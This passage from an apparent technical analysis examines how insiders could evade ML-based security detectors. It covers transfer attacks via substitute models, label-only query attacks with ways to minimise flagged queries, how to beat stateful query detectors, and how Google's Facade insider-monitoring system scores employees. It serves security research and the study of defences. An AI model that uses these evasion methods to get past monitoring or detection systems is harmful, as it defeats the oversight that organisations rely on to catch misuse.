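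When weights are unequal, it matters which signs are wrong. In the version of the example with 20 weights of size 0.4 and 80 of size 0.025, five wrong signs among the heavy weights are enough to stop an attack with ε = 0.3, while it takes 67 among the light ones. A substitute probably makes most of its mistakes on light weights, because a small difference in training can reverse the sign of a weight near zero. If so, real attacks should transfer better than the share of wrong signs suggests.

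### Transfer without any queries

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each substitute on a different 5,900, using the labels that came with the images, so the attacker never queried the target. They compared five types of model as substitutes, including SVMs, logistic regression and neural networks, and trained a more and a less complex version of each. They also used random forests as additional targets.

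Attacks built on simpler, more strongly regularised substitutes transferred better on average, and the difference was statistically significant for every type. The loss of these substitutes also varied less between training samples. Substitutes trained on only 20% of the data did nearly as well as those trained on all of it. However, an attacker using a simple substitute has to make larger changes to the input.

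Gradient alignment between the substitute and the target predicted the results well. The better aligned their gradients were, the closer the attack came to matching the damage of a white-box attack.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Drebin, the Android malware data, allowing the attacker to add up to 30 features to each app. The main findings held, but random forests were much more robust than they had been on digits, where small perturbations made using other models fooled them easily. In one tree from the digit experiment, a single pixel decided the label according to whether its brightness was above 0.002, and the attack had raised it from 0 to 0.028. A perturbation that changes nearly every pixel will probably cross some threshold like this in each tree. The Drebin attack changed only a few features, so it did not affect many of the trees.

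Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can get a small amount of similar data can succeed with "almost no knowledge of the model". But their attacker always knew the full feature set, which is the hardest thing for many insiders to get.

### Learning from the target's own labels

An attacker with little labelled data can use the target as an *oracle*, submitting inputs and recording the labels it returns. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed that this worked against models hosted by three companies.

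They started with 100 or 150 images of digits, asked the target to label them, and trained a first substitute on the answers. They then made new training images by moving each existing image x to

x + λ · sign(∇F(x))

where F is the substitute's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ is the step size. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels are informative about the target's decision boundary. The researchers had the target label these images as well, retrained the substitute, and repeated the process. Each round doubled the number of images. Random noise images didn't work as training data, probably because they were too unlike real digits.

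To measure success, they used FGSM on the substitute with ε = 0.3 and sent 10,000 altered test images to the target. The table gives the share that the target mislabelled.

| Service and starting images | Labels requested | Neural network substitute | Logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, 100 drawn by hand | 6,400 | 78.72% | not reported |
| MetaMind, 150 from MNIST | about 9,600 | 84.24% | not reported |
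| Amazon, 100 from MNIST | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon, 100 from MNIST | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google, 100 from MNIST | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google, 100 from MNIST | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

(The figure of 9,600 assumes that the 150 images doubled six times, as the 100 did.) The researchers reduced the 6,400 requests to 2,000, with error rates of 92% to 98%, by limiting the number of new images per round and periodically reversing the direction of the step.

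A substitute doesn't have to be a good classifier, as long as its gradient points in roughly the right direction. The substitute trained from hand-drawn digits was only 67% accurate on ordinary MNIST images, yet 79% of its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's model.

These results show that the method works on systems whose internals the attacker can't see, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a modern detector with protected features. Although the services were real, the researchers had trained the target models on them with MNIST data, and those models already mislabelled 5% to 8% of ordinary digits. The perturbation was large, at 30% of each pixel's full brightness range. An employee whose own activity the classifier scores could also hardly request 800 labels without attracting attention.

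### When the substitute has a different architecture

Papernot and colleagues tried nine substitute architectures against one locally trained network. With ε = 0.4, 76% of attacks transferred from the substitute with the target's own architecture, compared with 43% to 66% from the other eight. The largest drop came from removing the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. They call the effect of architecture limited, which seems to understate differences this large, although the gaps narrowed with larger perturbations.

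Newer tests show bigger differences. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. In the main tests, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, was the substitute and each pixel could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. These are the error rates for four of the attacks:

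| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| FGSM repeated for 10 steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Repeating FGSM made the attack much stronger against the substitute but weaker against the other two networks, because the perturbation fit ResNet-50 too closely. Momentum, which combines each gradient with those from earlier steps, partly corrects this. OPS, the best method in the comparison, calculates gradients under many random transformations and perturbations, so the result depends less on the details of one network.

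A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a safe target. Testing only repeated FGSM would have made ViT look nearly immune to attacks from ResNet-50. But the targets were standard research networks, not the strongest commercial systems of 2026, and the attacker could change every pixel. Many transformations that help with images, such as resizing and rotation, have no obvious equivalent for counts of logins or network packets.

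How the substitute is trained also matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image models, some trained normally and some trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. Adversarial examples made on the robust models transferred significantly better. This might be the same effect that Demontis and colleagues found with simpler substitutes, since robust models also tend to have smoother loss functions. A substitute trained exactly like the target is therefore not always the best choice.

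### When the training data or the features differ

Using different training data seems to weaken a substitute less than using a different architecture, at least when both datasets come from the same source. In Demontis's experiment, the substitutes shared no training images with the target and still worked. FENCE's attacks on the malicious-domain classifier also transferred to networks trained on other data, though much less reliably when the classes were balanced.

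Much less evidence exists about substitutes with the wrong features. *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning* (Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) tested transfer between a linear SVM, a non-linear SVM and a neural network that distinguished 3s from 8s using 784, 298 or 17 pixels. The substitute and target appear to have used the same pixels in each case, so the experiment shows the effect of giving both models fewer features, not of giving the substitute only some of the target's features.

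It does provide another example of attacks that stop too soon. With all 784 pixels, adversarial examples made on the linear model had little effect on the other two models. The attack stopped as soon as the label changed, which took a median of 903 iterations for the linear model and 1,911 for the neural network, so the examples made on the linear model hadn't changed enough to fool the others.

For mismatched features, we have to rely mainly on the cropped-image experiment by Suciu and colleagues and on the transfer formula. If the substitute has only k of the target's n equally weighted features, with every sign correct, the gradient alignment is √(k/n). With 50 of 100 features, the alignment is 0.71, which agrees with the earlier calculation of how much longer the L2 perturbation must be.

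An attacker who is missing some features can also get fewer signs wrong before the attack fails. With 80 of the 100 features and ε = 0.3, the attacker can lower the score by at most 2.4. The attack then fails once seven of the 80 signs are wrong, compared with 17 when the attacker knows all 100 features. Extra features that the target doesn't use have no effect on its score, but the attacker may waste effort changing them.

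### How long a former employee's knowledge lasts

A former employee who remembers or has kept a model's weights can use them as a substitute after the organisation retrains the model. The attack is then a transfer attack rather than a white-box attack.

Wei and colleagues found that the same attack behaves differently after seemingly minor changes in training. They trained a digit classifier for 1, 10 or 30 passes through the data and ran a targeted attack on each version. The easiest wrong labels to produce were 2, 3 and 8 after 10 passes, and 2, 4 and 5 after 30. Halving or doubling the size of the network's internal layers also changed which attacks were easy, though less than training length did. Under FGSM, networks built with the TensorFlow and Theano frameworks were more vulnerable than those built with Caffe and Torch.

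Wei and colleagues attribute these differences to the parameters each network learned, which determine its gradients. They appear to have attacked each network using its own gradients, so they didn't test whether adversarial examples transfer from one version to another. We can infer that a former employee's memory of which attacks were easy may be wrong after retraining, but we can't tell how often an old adversarial example would fail.

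*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) provides a more direct measurement, using 1,130 malware samples and a model retrained with a different random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and other random choices in training. With 10 bytes changed, attacks made on one model succeeded against the other 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target itself. Retraining therefore stopped more than half of the attacks that would have worked.

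The effect of further retraining probably depends on how the organisation does it. Suppose first that each retraining updates the existing weights and reverses a random share r of the signs in the 100-feature example. After t updates, the expected alignment between the old and current weights is (1 − 2r)ᵗ. The next table shows how many updates an attack based on the old weights would survive on average.

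| Signs reversed per update | Updates survived with ε = 0.3 | Updates survived with ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 26 |
| 5% | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 4 |

These rates are invented for illustration, and real updates would not reverse signs at random.

Suppose the organisation trains a new model from scratch each time, on similar data and with the same features. The tenth version is then no more different from the first than the second was. Most of the drop in the attack's success rate should come with the first retraining, and the rate should then stay roughly level until the data or the features change. In the malware example, it would be about 35% after either one retraining or ten. This inference was not tested in these studies, but it fits Stevinson and colleagues' finding that correlations in the data largely determined whether attacks transferred between separately trained networks.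 If it is right, how much the organisation's data have changed matters more than how many months old the attacker's knowledge is.

An employee who has seen several versions of the model is in a stronger position. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024), which studies how to replace a model after a leak, assumes an attacker who holds every earlier version. This attacker can look for one input that fools all of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes this method as among the simplest and most effective ways to improve transfer. A perturbation that works on several past versions is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them.

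Knowledge of the features should last longest, because retraining replaces the weights automatically, while the features change only when somebody redesigns the pipeline. A former data scientist who remembers the feature list and has similar data can train a new substitute at any time without the old weights. However, they cannot measure how well any substitute is aligned with the current model, so they would have to guess how much larger to make the perturbation.

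## Whether the attacker can see that a perturbation worked

An attacker who can see how the target responds to a perturbation can correct a bad guess and try again, so feedback can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge. How much it helps depends on what the attacker sees:

| What the attacker sees | The search it allows |
|---|---|
| A local copy of the model | Any attack, with unlimited attempts |
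| The target's score for each input | Estimating the gradient from small changes in the score |
| The label only | Finding the decision boundary and following it |
| A visible reaction, such as a blocked connection | The same search as with labels, but slower and with more errors |
| A human response days or weeks later | A handful of attempts |
| Nothing | A single blind attempt |

### Estimating the gradient from scores

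An attacker who sees scores can measure the gradient without knowing any weights. The simplest method is to use finite differences, as in the faster attack on tree ensembles described earlier:

wᵢ ≈ (g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x)) / h

Here h is a small change and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so only feature i changes. The result is exact for a linear model, so in the 100-feature example the attacker could learn every weight with 101 queries, one for the original file and one for each feature.

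A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker would need a query for each to estimate a single gradient this way. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes two common shortcuts. In NES, the attacker adds random noise to all the pixels at once, records the change in the score, and combines many such measurements into an estimate of the gradient. In the Square attack, the attacker tries random changes to square patches of the image, using smaller patches as the attack goes on, without estimating a gradient.

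A defender can make scores less useful to the attacker by rounding them or adding noise. Changing one feature of the 100-feature detector by 0.3 moves the true score by 0.03, which the attacker would not see if the detector rounded its scores to the nearest 0.1. They would have to change the feature by a whole unit to learn the sign of its weight.

Many security systems don't show scores to the people they classify. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, doubt that any security-critical system would return them. That is probably too strong, since an email filter exposed its scores in the Proofpoint case, which the next section covers. They also note that score-based attacks usually start from the original malicious input and work outwards, so the system detects nearly every query.

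### Following the boundary from labels

An attacker who sees only labels usually can't tell whether a small change helped, because the label stays the same. The exception is at the decision boundary, where even a tiny change can flip it. Label-only attacks therefore start by finding the boundary. HopSkipJump, one of the best known, works roughly like this:

1. Start with an input that already gets the wanted label, however different it is from the original.
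2. Move back towards the original by bisection, testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary, until the interval is very short.
3. Make many small random changes at that point and record the label for each. Average the changes, counting those that gave the wanted label as positive and the others as negative. The average is an estimate of the gradient's direction.
4. Take a step in that direction, halving it until the input has the wanted label.
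5. Return to step 2, and stop when the perturbation is small enough.

A label gives the attacker much less information than a score. In the 100-feature example, 100 random changes in step 3 would give a direction with an expected alignment of about 0.63 with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect. With 1,000 changes, it would be about 0.93. For the photograph with 150,528 values, 1,000 changes would give an alignment of less than 0.07, so the attacker has to repeat the cycle many times.

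The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Later attacks need far fewer. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of them against the image network ResNet-50 and counted the queries the median attack took to reach a given perturbation size. They called a query "flagged" if the network gave it the label the attacker was trying to avoid.

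| Attack | Perturbation size | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 norm of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 norm of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 norm of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 norm of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ norm of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ norm of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

RayS needs few queries because it moves every pixel by the same amount and searches only over whether each goes up or down. The number also depends on how small a perturbation the attacker wants. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) still describes label-only attacks as often needing up to tens of thousands of similar queries.

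These numbers can overstate how many queries an insider needs. In HopSkipJump, the attacker has the wanted label from the first step and spends the remaining queries making the perturbation smaller. A small perturbation matters for photographs, where a large change would be obvious. An insider who needs only the label and can tolerate a larger change could stop much sooner.

### The 100-feature example, with labels and without

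Suppose the attacker knows the signs of all 100 weights but not the file's exact score. From experience with similar files, they believe the score is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The true score is 2.3, so they need an ε just over 0.23.

With label feedback, the attacker can find this value by bisection. They start with the range from 0 to 0.4, since 0.4 would be enough for almost any score they consider possible.

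| Query | ε tried | True score (hidden) | Label | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | malicious | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | legitimate | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.2 | legitimate | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.05 | malicious | 0.225 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2375 | −0.075 | legitimate | 0.225 to 0.2375 |

Each query halves the range, so five queries reduce it from 0.4 to 0.4/2⁵ = 0.0125. The attacker can now use ε = 0.2375 and know that it works.

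Without feedback, the attacker has to choose ε in advance. A perturbation that lowers the score by s succeeds if the original score was below s, so the normal distribution gives the probability of success. The last column gives the probability that ten perturbed files all succeed, if their scores are independent.

| Fall in score | ε | One file succeeds | Ten files all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
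| 2.0 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 84% | 18% |
| 3.0 | 0.30 | 98% | 79% |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 99.9% | 99% |

The average file needs an ε of 0.2, but an attacker who wants a 98% chance of success without feedback has to use 0.3. An attacker who wants ten files to get through needs an even larger ε. The last column is probably more relevant to an employee whose activity the classifier scores every day, since one detection may be enough to start an investigation.

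This calculation assumes that the attacker changes each feature in the right direction. Someone who changes features at random is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, warn that blind changes to network traffic can make it easier to detect than the unaltered version. An attacker without feedback wouldn't know that this had happened.

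### The two obstacles to querying a detector

The attacks above assume that the attacker can send the classifier an input and see its answer. Apruzzese and colleagues list this feedback as one of five powers an attacker may have against network intrusion detection, and identify two obstacles to getting it.

An attacker who queries the classifier risks being detected, because every query puts more suspicious traffic on the network and most organisations have other defences that might notice it. A burst of queries could set off even a simple alarm for unusual traffic volumes. Spreading the queries over days or weeks reduces that risk, but gives the defenders more time to find the attacker by other means.

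The second obstacle is getting any feedback at all. An intrusion detector sends its alerts to the security administrators, not to the person who generated the traffic. An attacker may have to wait until an administrator has investigated the alert and introduced a rule that affects them, which can take a long time and may never happen. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three situations in which an attacker could see the output more directly:

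- *Automatic blocking.* If the detector is connected to a system that stops malicious traffic, the attacker can check which connections reach their destination. But they have to know that the blocking depends on this detector and applies to their kind of traffic.
- *Access to the logs or the console.* Apruzzese and colleagues consider this unlikely because only the detector's administrators have access.
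- *A commercial product.* The attacker can buy the same detector and test it privately, without any limit on queries. They first have to find out which product the organisation uses, pay for it, and reproduce the organisation's network closely enough for the results to carry over.

To learn much, an attacker has to get answers to queries and make more than a couple of them without being caught. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a motivated attacker might realistically get a few uncertain answers.

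Their attacker is an outsider, and some insiders face different obstacles. The second obstacle disappears for a security analyst, who can already see the alerts, although the console may record what the analyst looks at. elShehaby and Matrawy also say it is unclear how anyone but an insider could query an intrusion detector. An ordinary employee has no console, but may learn the result from a blocked upload or a rejected email, and may know which security product runs on their laptop.

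The first obstacle can be worse for an employee than for an outsider. When a classifier scores people's behaviour, each query is an action the employee takes under their own name. If the system calculates scores once a day, the five bisection queries above take five working days and trigger alerts on two of them.

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker with enough access to read the detector's output wouldn't need gradients, because simple trial and error would do. They conclude that this is no longer really a machine learning problem. But trial and error is itself a query-based attack, and methods like HopSkipJump are ways of doing it with fewer trials. An analyst who can read the console but has to generate real traffic for every attempt would have a strong reason to keep that number low.

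### Why the absence of an alarm is weak evidence

An attacker who sends a perturbed input and sees no reaction may conclude that the perturbation worked. How reasonable this conclusion is depends on what they would have seen if the perturbation had failed.

Suppose the attacker lowers the score by 2.0 in the example above, which has a 50% chance of success. If the system immediately blocks 90% of the files it detects and the attacker's file gets through, the probability that the perturbation worked rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If alerts instead go only to analysts, who visibly respond to one detection in five within a month, a month with no visible response raises the probability only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%.

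An insider may hear nothing even when the classifier has raised an alert. The alert may still be in a queue, or an analyst may have dismissed it as a false alarm. Investigators may also watch an employee for some time before confronting them, to find out what else the person is doing. An employee who takes the silence as success and repeats the activity would then add to the evidence against them.

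A visible reaction can mislead the attacker too. If the security team calls an employee, another detector or a colleague's complaint may have prompted the call. An attacker who wrongly attributes the call to the classifier will then misdirect the search for a perturbation that works.

### The cost of a flagged query

Until recently, researchers compared label-only attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for security systems, because queries that the system flags cost the attacker much more than those it lets through. A social media user can upload a thousand harmless photographs without trouble, but a few forbidden ones can get the account suspended. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

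(all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

By this measure, bisection is a poor way to find the boundary, since about half its queries land on the wrong side. The alternative is a *line search*, which starts from an input that the system accepts and moves towards the original in small steps until the system flags a query. It takes more queries, but only the last one is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the "egg-dropping problem", in which someone with a single egg must find the highest floor from which it can fall without breaking. The only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

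Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that accepted queries aren't free either. They propose a search between these two extremes, which divides the remaining range unequally according to the relative costs. If a flagged query costs three times as much as an accepted one, the attacker tests a point a quarter of the way from the accepted end. The three methods give these results for the file with a score of 2.3, starting from ε = 0.4 and stopping at the same precision:

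| Search | Total queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 5 | 2 |
| Unequal division (1:3) | 6 | 1 |
| Line search | 14 | 1 |

For this file, the unequal division results in one fewer flagged query but two more accepted ones. The line search does no better here, but it never produces more than one flagged query per search, while the unequal division can.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks using line searches, which reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. They also tested a commercial detector of sexual images. Against it, the ordinary version of RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. They estimated that the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25, based on Meta's published rules, which restrict an account after seven violations. The perturbations were noticeable, but the content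 of the images was still recognisable.

The increase in total queries was much larger for attacks that minimise the L2 norm. The redesigned versions made 350 to 1,420 times as many, which Debenedetti and colleagues consider likely to be impractical. Salmani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends accounts after ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million accepted ones would use up 10 accounts because of the violations, but about 400 because of the daily limit. Their method adjusts both the search for the boundary and the estimate of the gradient to the relative weight given to flagged and accepted queries. It reduced the weighted query total by up to 40% in some settings.

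All these estimates assume that the attacker can open another account after losing one. An employee normally has one identity at work and can't replace it after a suspension. For most insiders, a flagged query therefore probably costs much more than the thousand or ten thousand times the basic cost that Debenedetti and colleagues estimate for social media. Even the 79 flagged queries of the redesigned RayS attack would then be far too many.

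### Detecting a series of similar queries

A defender can also look for signs that an attacker is searching for a perturbation that works. Query-based attacks send many slightly different versions of the same input, which ordinary users rarely do. A *stateful defence* stores past queries and compares each new one with them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes its four parts: the classifier, a method of extracting features to compare, a store of past queries, and a similarity threshold. If a new query is more similar to a stored one than the threshold allows, the system rejects it or bans the account.

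Feng and colleagues compare four such defences. The original keeps a separate store of queries for each account and bans the user if a query is too close on average to its 50 nearest neighbours. An attacker can evade this by spreading the queries over several accounts, so a later defence, Blacklight, uses one store for everybody. It converts segments of each image into short codes called hashes and rejects a query that shares too many hashes with an earlier one. Its designers reported that no attack they tested succeeded. The store has to be emptied about once a day, but they estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

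Feng and colleagues then broke all four defences with a method called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The method uses the fact that rejections also show the attacker which queries are too similar to get past the defence. The attacker first uses rejections to learn how different the queries have to be, then runs an ordinary attack with queries spaced that far apart, replacing any that the defence still rejects. Against the best defences, this raised the success rate from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets.

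Researchers have since proposed stronger defences. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that the earlier ones were weak because they compared queries one pair at a time, which also causes false alarms when harmless queries are alike. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports a detector that caught six OARS-enhanced attacks after an average of three queries or fewer and reduced their success rate to zero.

The newest of these defences, by Lee and colleagues, first picks out groups of similar queries, using secret random choices so that the attacker can't predict which parts of an image it will compare. It then examines how the classifier's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker's queries leave a pattern over time because each one depends on earlier answers, whereas consecutive frames from a security camera look alike but don't depend on the classifier's output. In their tests, the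 defence detected up to 100% of attack sequences, including those enhanced with OARS, and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. They reported a 42% false alarm rate for a leading alternative.

A rate of 6% may still be too high in practice. If one sequence in 10,000 is an attack, the defence could raise about 600 false alarms for every attack. It is also unclear how long the result will hold. OARS dates from 2023, and an attacker who studied the new defence might find another weakness, as Lee and colleagues did with Blacklight.

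These defences were mostly built for images, and it isn't obvious how well they would work on human behaviour. An employee's working days are usually much alike, so a simple similarity check would flag nearly everyone. The second stage of Lee's defence seems more promising, since an employee who adjusts their behaviour after every alert might leave a similar pattern. But an employee who gets no feedback can't adjust in this way. And if an attacker prepares the perturbation on a substitute model or an offline copy and submits only the final version, a stateful defence has no earlier queries to compare it with.

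### Observing a detector indirectly

A detector that returns no output to the attacker may still have side effects, such as taking longer to process some traffic. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, tested whether an attacker could use such effects to choose which features to change. They built the target intrusion detector themselves by training a random forest on a public dataset of simulated network traffic.

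The researchers made slight changes to the traffic and recorded the system's response time, processor use, memory use, lost packets and processing delay. They then used statistical tests to find features whose changes were associated with shifts in these measurements. They found four: the duration of a connection, its total packets, and its packets and bytes per second. After they altered these features, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 97% to 44%.

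The second figure is more relevant to an attacker. For accuracy to fall to 48%, the detector must also have started labeling a lot of harmless traffic as malicious, which suggests the researchers altered harmless traffic too. A real attacker doesn't control everyone else's connections and wouldn't want to cause extra alarms.

The study also provides little evidence that the attack worked because of the indirect observations. It doesn't compare the attack with altering four features at random, or the four that any expert would have guessed. One of the links it cites as support, between packets per second and processor use, has a p-value of 0.24, well above the study's own threshold of 0.05. A longer processing time may mean only that the traffic took more work to handle, not that the classifier's score went up.

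An outsider can measure response times, but processor and memory use are normally visible only to someone with access to the machine that runs the detector. The method might therefore suit a system administrator better than the outsider it was designed for. elShehaby and Matrawy add that these measurements vary with network load and hardware, and that collecting them takes a long time, which increases the risk of discovery.

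### What an offline copy can confirm

Some insiders get their best feedback from a copy of the model on their own computer. A data scientist may have a saved version with all its weights, and a security engineer may have a test installation of a commercial product. Either can try any number of perturbations without querying the real system.

An insider with a copy of the model can test whether a perturbation changes the label on that version, and by what margin. If the copy includes the software that calculates the features, the insider can also check that a real file or connection produces the intended values, and look for side effects. Predictions made from such tests can be accurate, as they were for the attacker in Šrndić and Laskov's study who had PDFrate's original training data and the right type of classifier.

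A copy can't confirm four things about the system in use:

- *The current weights.* The organisation may have retrained the model since the insider made the copy.
- *The current threshold.* Analysts can change it in a few seconds, for example to reduce the number of alerts.
- *Other detectors.* Another system may examine the same activity using different features.
- *Human review.* A person may look at the activity even if no software flags it.

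Errors in the first two can combine. Suppose a perturbed file scores −1.0 on the insider's copy, where the threshold is zero. If retraining has reversed 10 of the 100 signs, the real score is −0.4 and the file still passes. It also passes if the security team has only lowered the threshold to −0.5. If both have happened, the detector flags the file, because −0.4 is above the new threshold.

elShehaby and Matrawy measured how quickly a copy can go out of date. They built three intrusion detectors (two neural networks and an SVM) and retrained them daily for three days on old and new traffic. Attacks computed from a model's current gradients greatly reduced its accuracy. When the researchers used the same gradients a day later, after one retraining, all three detectors were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy stayed at about that level on the third day, which fits the previous section's suggestion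 that the first retraining does most of the damage to an attacker's knowledge.

Three days is a short test, and the detectors' training data changed along with their weights. elShehaby and Matrawy also note that some adversarial examples may survive an update, and that an update can create new weaknesses. In the malware experiment described earlier, about a third of attacks still worked on a retrained model. An insider with an outdated copy can't tell whether a particular perturbation still works.

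An insider can learn more about the other detectors and the reviewers by asking colleagues or reading internal documents than by running the copy. Even then, it's hard to predict what a reviewer will notice. For example, an insider who adds hundreds of pointless connections to lower a score might get past the model, but an analyst investigating a slow network might then ask what the connections are for.

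## Insiders in practice: monitoring systems and recorded attacks

Google has used a classifier called Facade since 2018 to look for insiders who misuse their access to company data. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain how it works and report a test on colleagues who played rogue employees. (Alex Kantchelian also worked on the attacks on tree ensembles described earlier.)

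Facade is designed to detect both employees who abuse their own access and outsiders who trick an employee or steal their credentials. A detector that counts downloads would notice someone copying thousands of files but could miss a thief who takes only one chip design, so Facade scores each access separately.

### How Facade scores an employee

An event in Facade is one person opening one resource, such as a document, a database table or an internal website. The model receives two sets of features for each event:

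- *Action features* describe the resource by listing the people who used it before, weighted by how often they did so. They contain nothing about what the document says.
- *Context features* describe the person. They include the type of job and the length of employment, but consist mainly of lists of colleagues: the people they meet, review code with, or share a manager or cost centre with. Google leaves out private meetings.

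In effect, the model compares the people who normally use a document with the people who work with whoever has just opened it.

One neural network converts the context features into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the person's position in the company. A second network does the same for the action features, with a separate version for each type of resource. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two embeddings. Because each embedding has a length of 1, this is

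score = 1 − (context embedding · action embedding)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and an employee's context was (0.28, 0.96). A document with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) would get a score of 1 − 0.936, or about 0.06, which is unremarkable. A document at (1, 0) would get 0.72. Embeddings have no negative entries, so scores fall between 0 and 1.

Google has far too few known insider attacks to train such a model on, so its researchers assume that nearly all past events were harmless and create artificial anomalies by mismatching users and documents. If Alice opened document A and Bob opened document B, they label those two events as normal, and "Alice opened B" and "Bob opened A" as anomalous. They use ten mismatched pairs for every real one.

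Some mismatched pairs are perfectly normal, for instance when Alice and Bob are on the same team. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, this doesn't matter. The best possible classifier still ranks events by their *lift*:

P(action, context) / (P(action) × P(context))

Lift measures how much more often a group of employees uses a resource than employees in general do. If a table accounts for 0.001% of all accesses but 0.5% of those by people in finance, its lift for finance staff is 500, and those who open it get a low anomaly score. Opening a rarely used table is therefore suspicious only when the person belongs to a group with a low lift for it.

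### From single events to people

Google's employees generate about 10 billion events a year after the researchers remove duplicates, so Facade also produces a total for each person. It groups the person's events from the past seven days into clusters of similar actions, then adds up the highest score from each cluster. For example, someone who opened ten related documents, the highest scoring 0.7, and one unrelated table scoring 0.6 would have a total of 1.3. Opening a hundred more related documents would add nothing unless one of them scored above 0.7. If Facade added up every score, the busiest employees would have the highest totals.

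Kantchelian and colleagues also wanted a total that ordinary work could never lower, to prevent the kind of dilution that worked in the botnet attack. They acknowledge that their clustering method doesn't follow this rule perfectly.

Security analysts investigate the people with the highest totals, so the threshold depends on how many people the analysts have time to investigate and on everyone else's scores that week.

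### Fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, Google asked 15 full-time employees to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Each chose one of four targets: a media-sharing platform, a hardware product, AI research or security research. They used their own credentials and took no data out of the company. Investigators later matched 980 events in Facade to the volunteers' reports. Google had trained the model on a year of data ending 90 days before the exercise.

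Kantchelian and colleagues first calculated how many of the highest-scoring events an analyst would have to audit to find an attack. The daily numbers below follow from the 10 billion events a year.

| Share of events audited | Audits per day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | about 80 | The highest-ranked one |
| 0.001% | about 270 | Four, all from the hardware scenario |
| 0.01% | about 2,700 | Some from three of the four scenarios, including nearly 10% of the hardware events |

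At Google, even a false positive rate below 0.0003% could mean dozens of audits a day to find one event. Ranking people worked much better. With 10 audits a day, analysts would have found 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers. Simpler ways of combining the scores, such as taking the maximum or the sum, required many times more audits to do as well.

Ten audits a day for two weeks is 140 audits, so at least 136 would have been of people who weren't among the volunteers. The other 11 or 12 attackers would have escaped notice. Kantchelian and colleagues accept a low detection rate to keep the workload manageable for analysts, and a single discovery can lead investigators to the rest of an attack. However, their calculation holds only if an analyst who audits an attacker always recognises the attack.

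The exercise measured how well Facade finds people who go looking for secrets, not its robust accuracy, because the volunteers were told to find information rather than to lower their scores. They were also few, and most were software engineers with an interest in security.

Facade can't detect an employee who steals files directly relevant to their own job, because opening those files is normal for that person. Google relies on other defences for such cases. This error isn't an adversarial example, since the employee hasn't changed anything to cause it. Facade could therefore be perfectly robust to perturbations and still miss some of the most damaging thefts. It also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which don't have colleagues in the sense its features require.

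### What Google's employees can know about Facade
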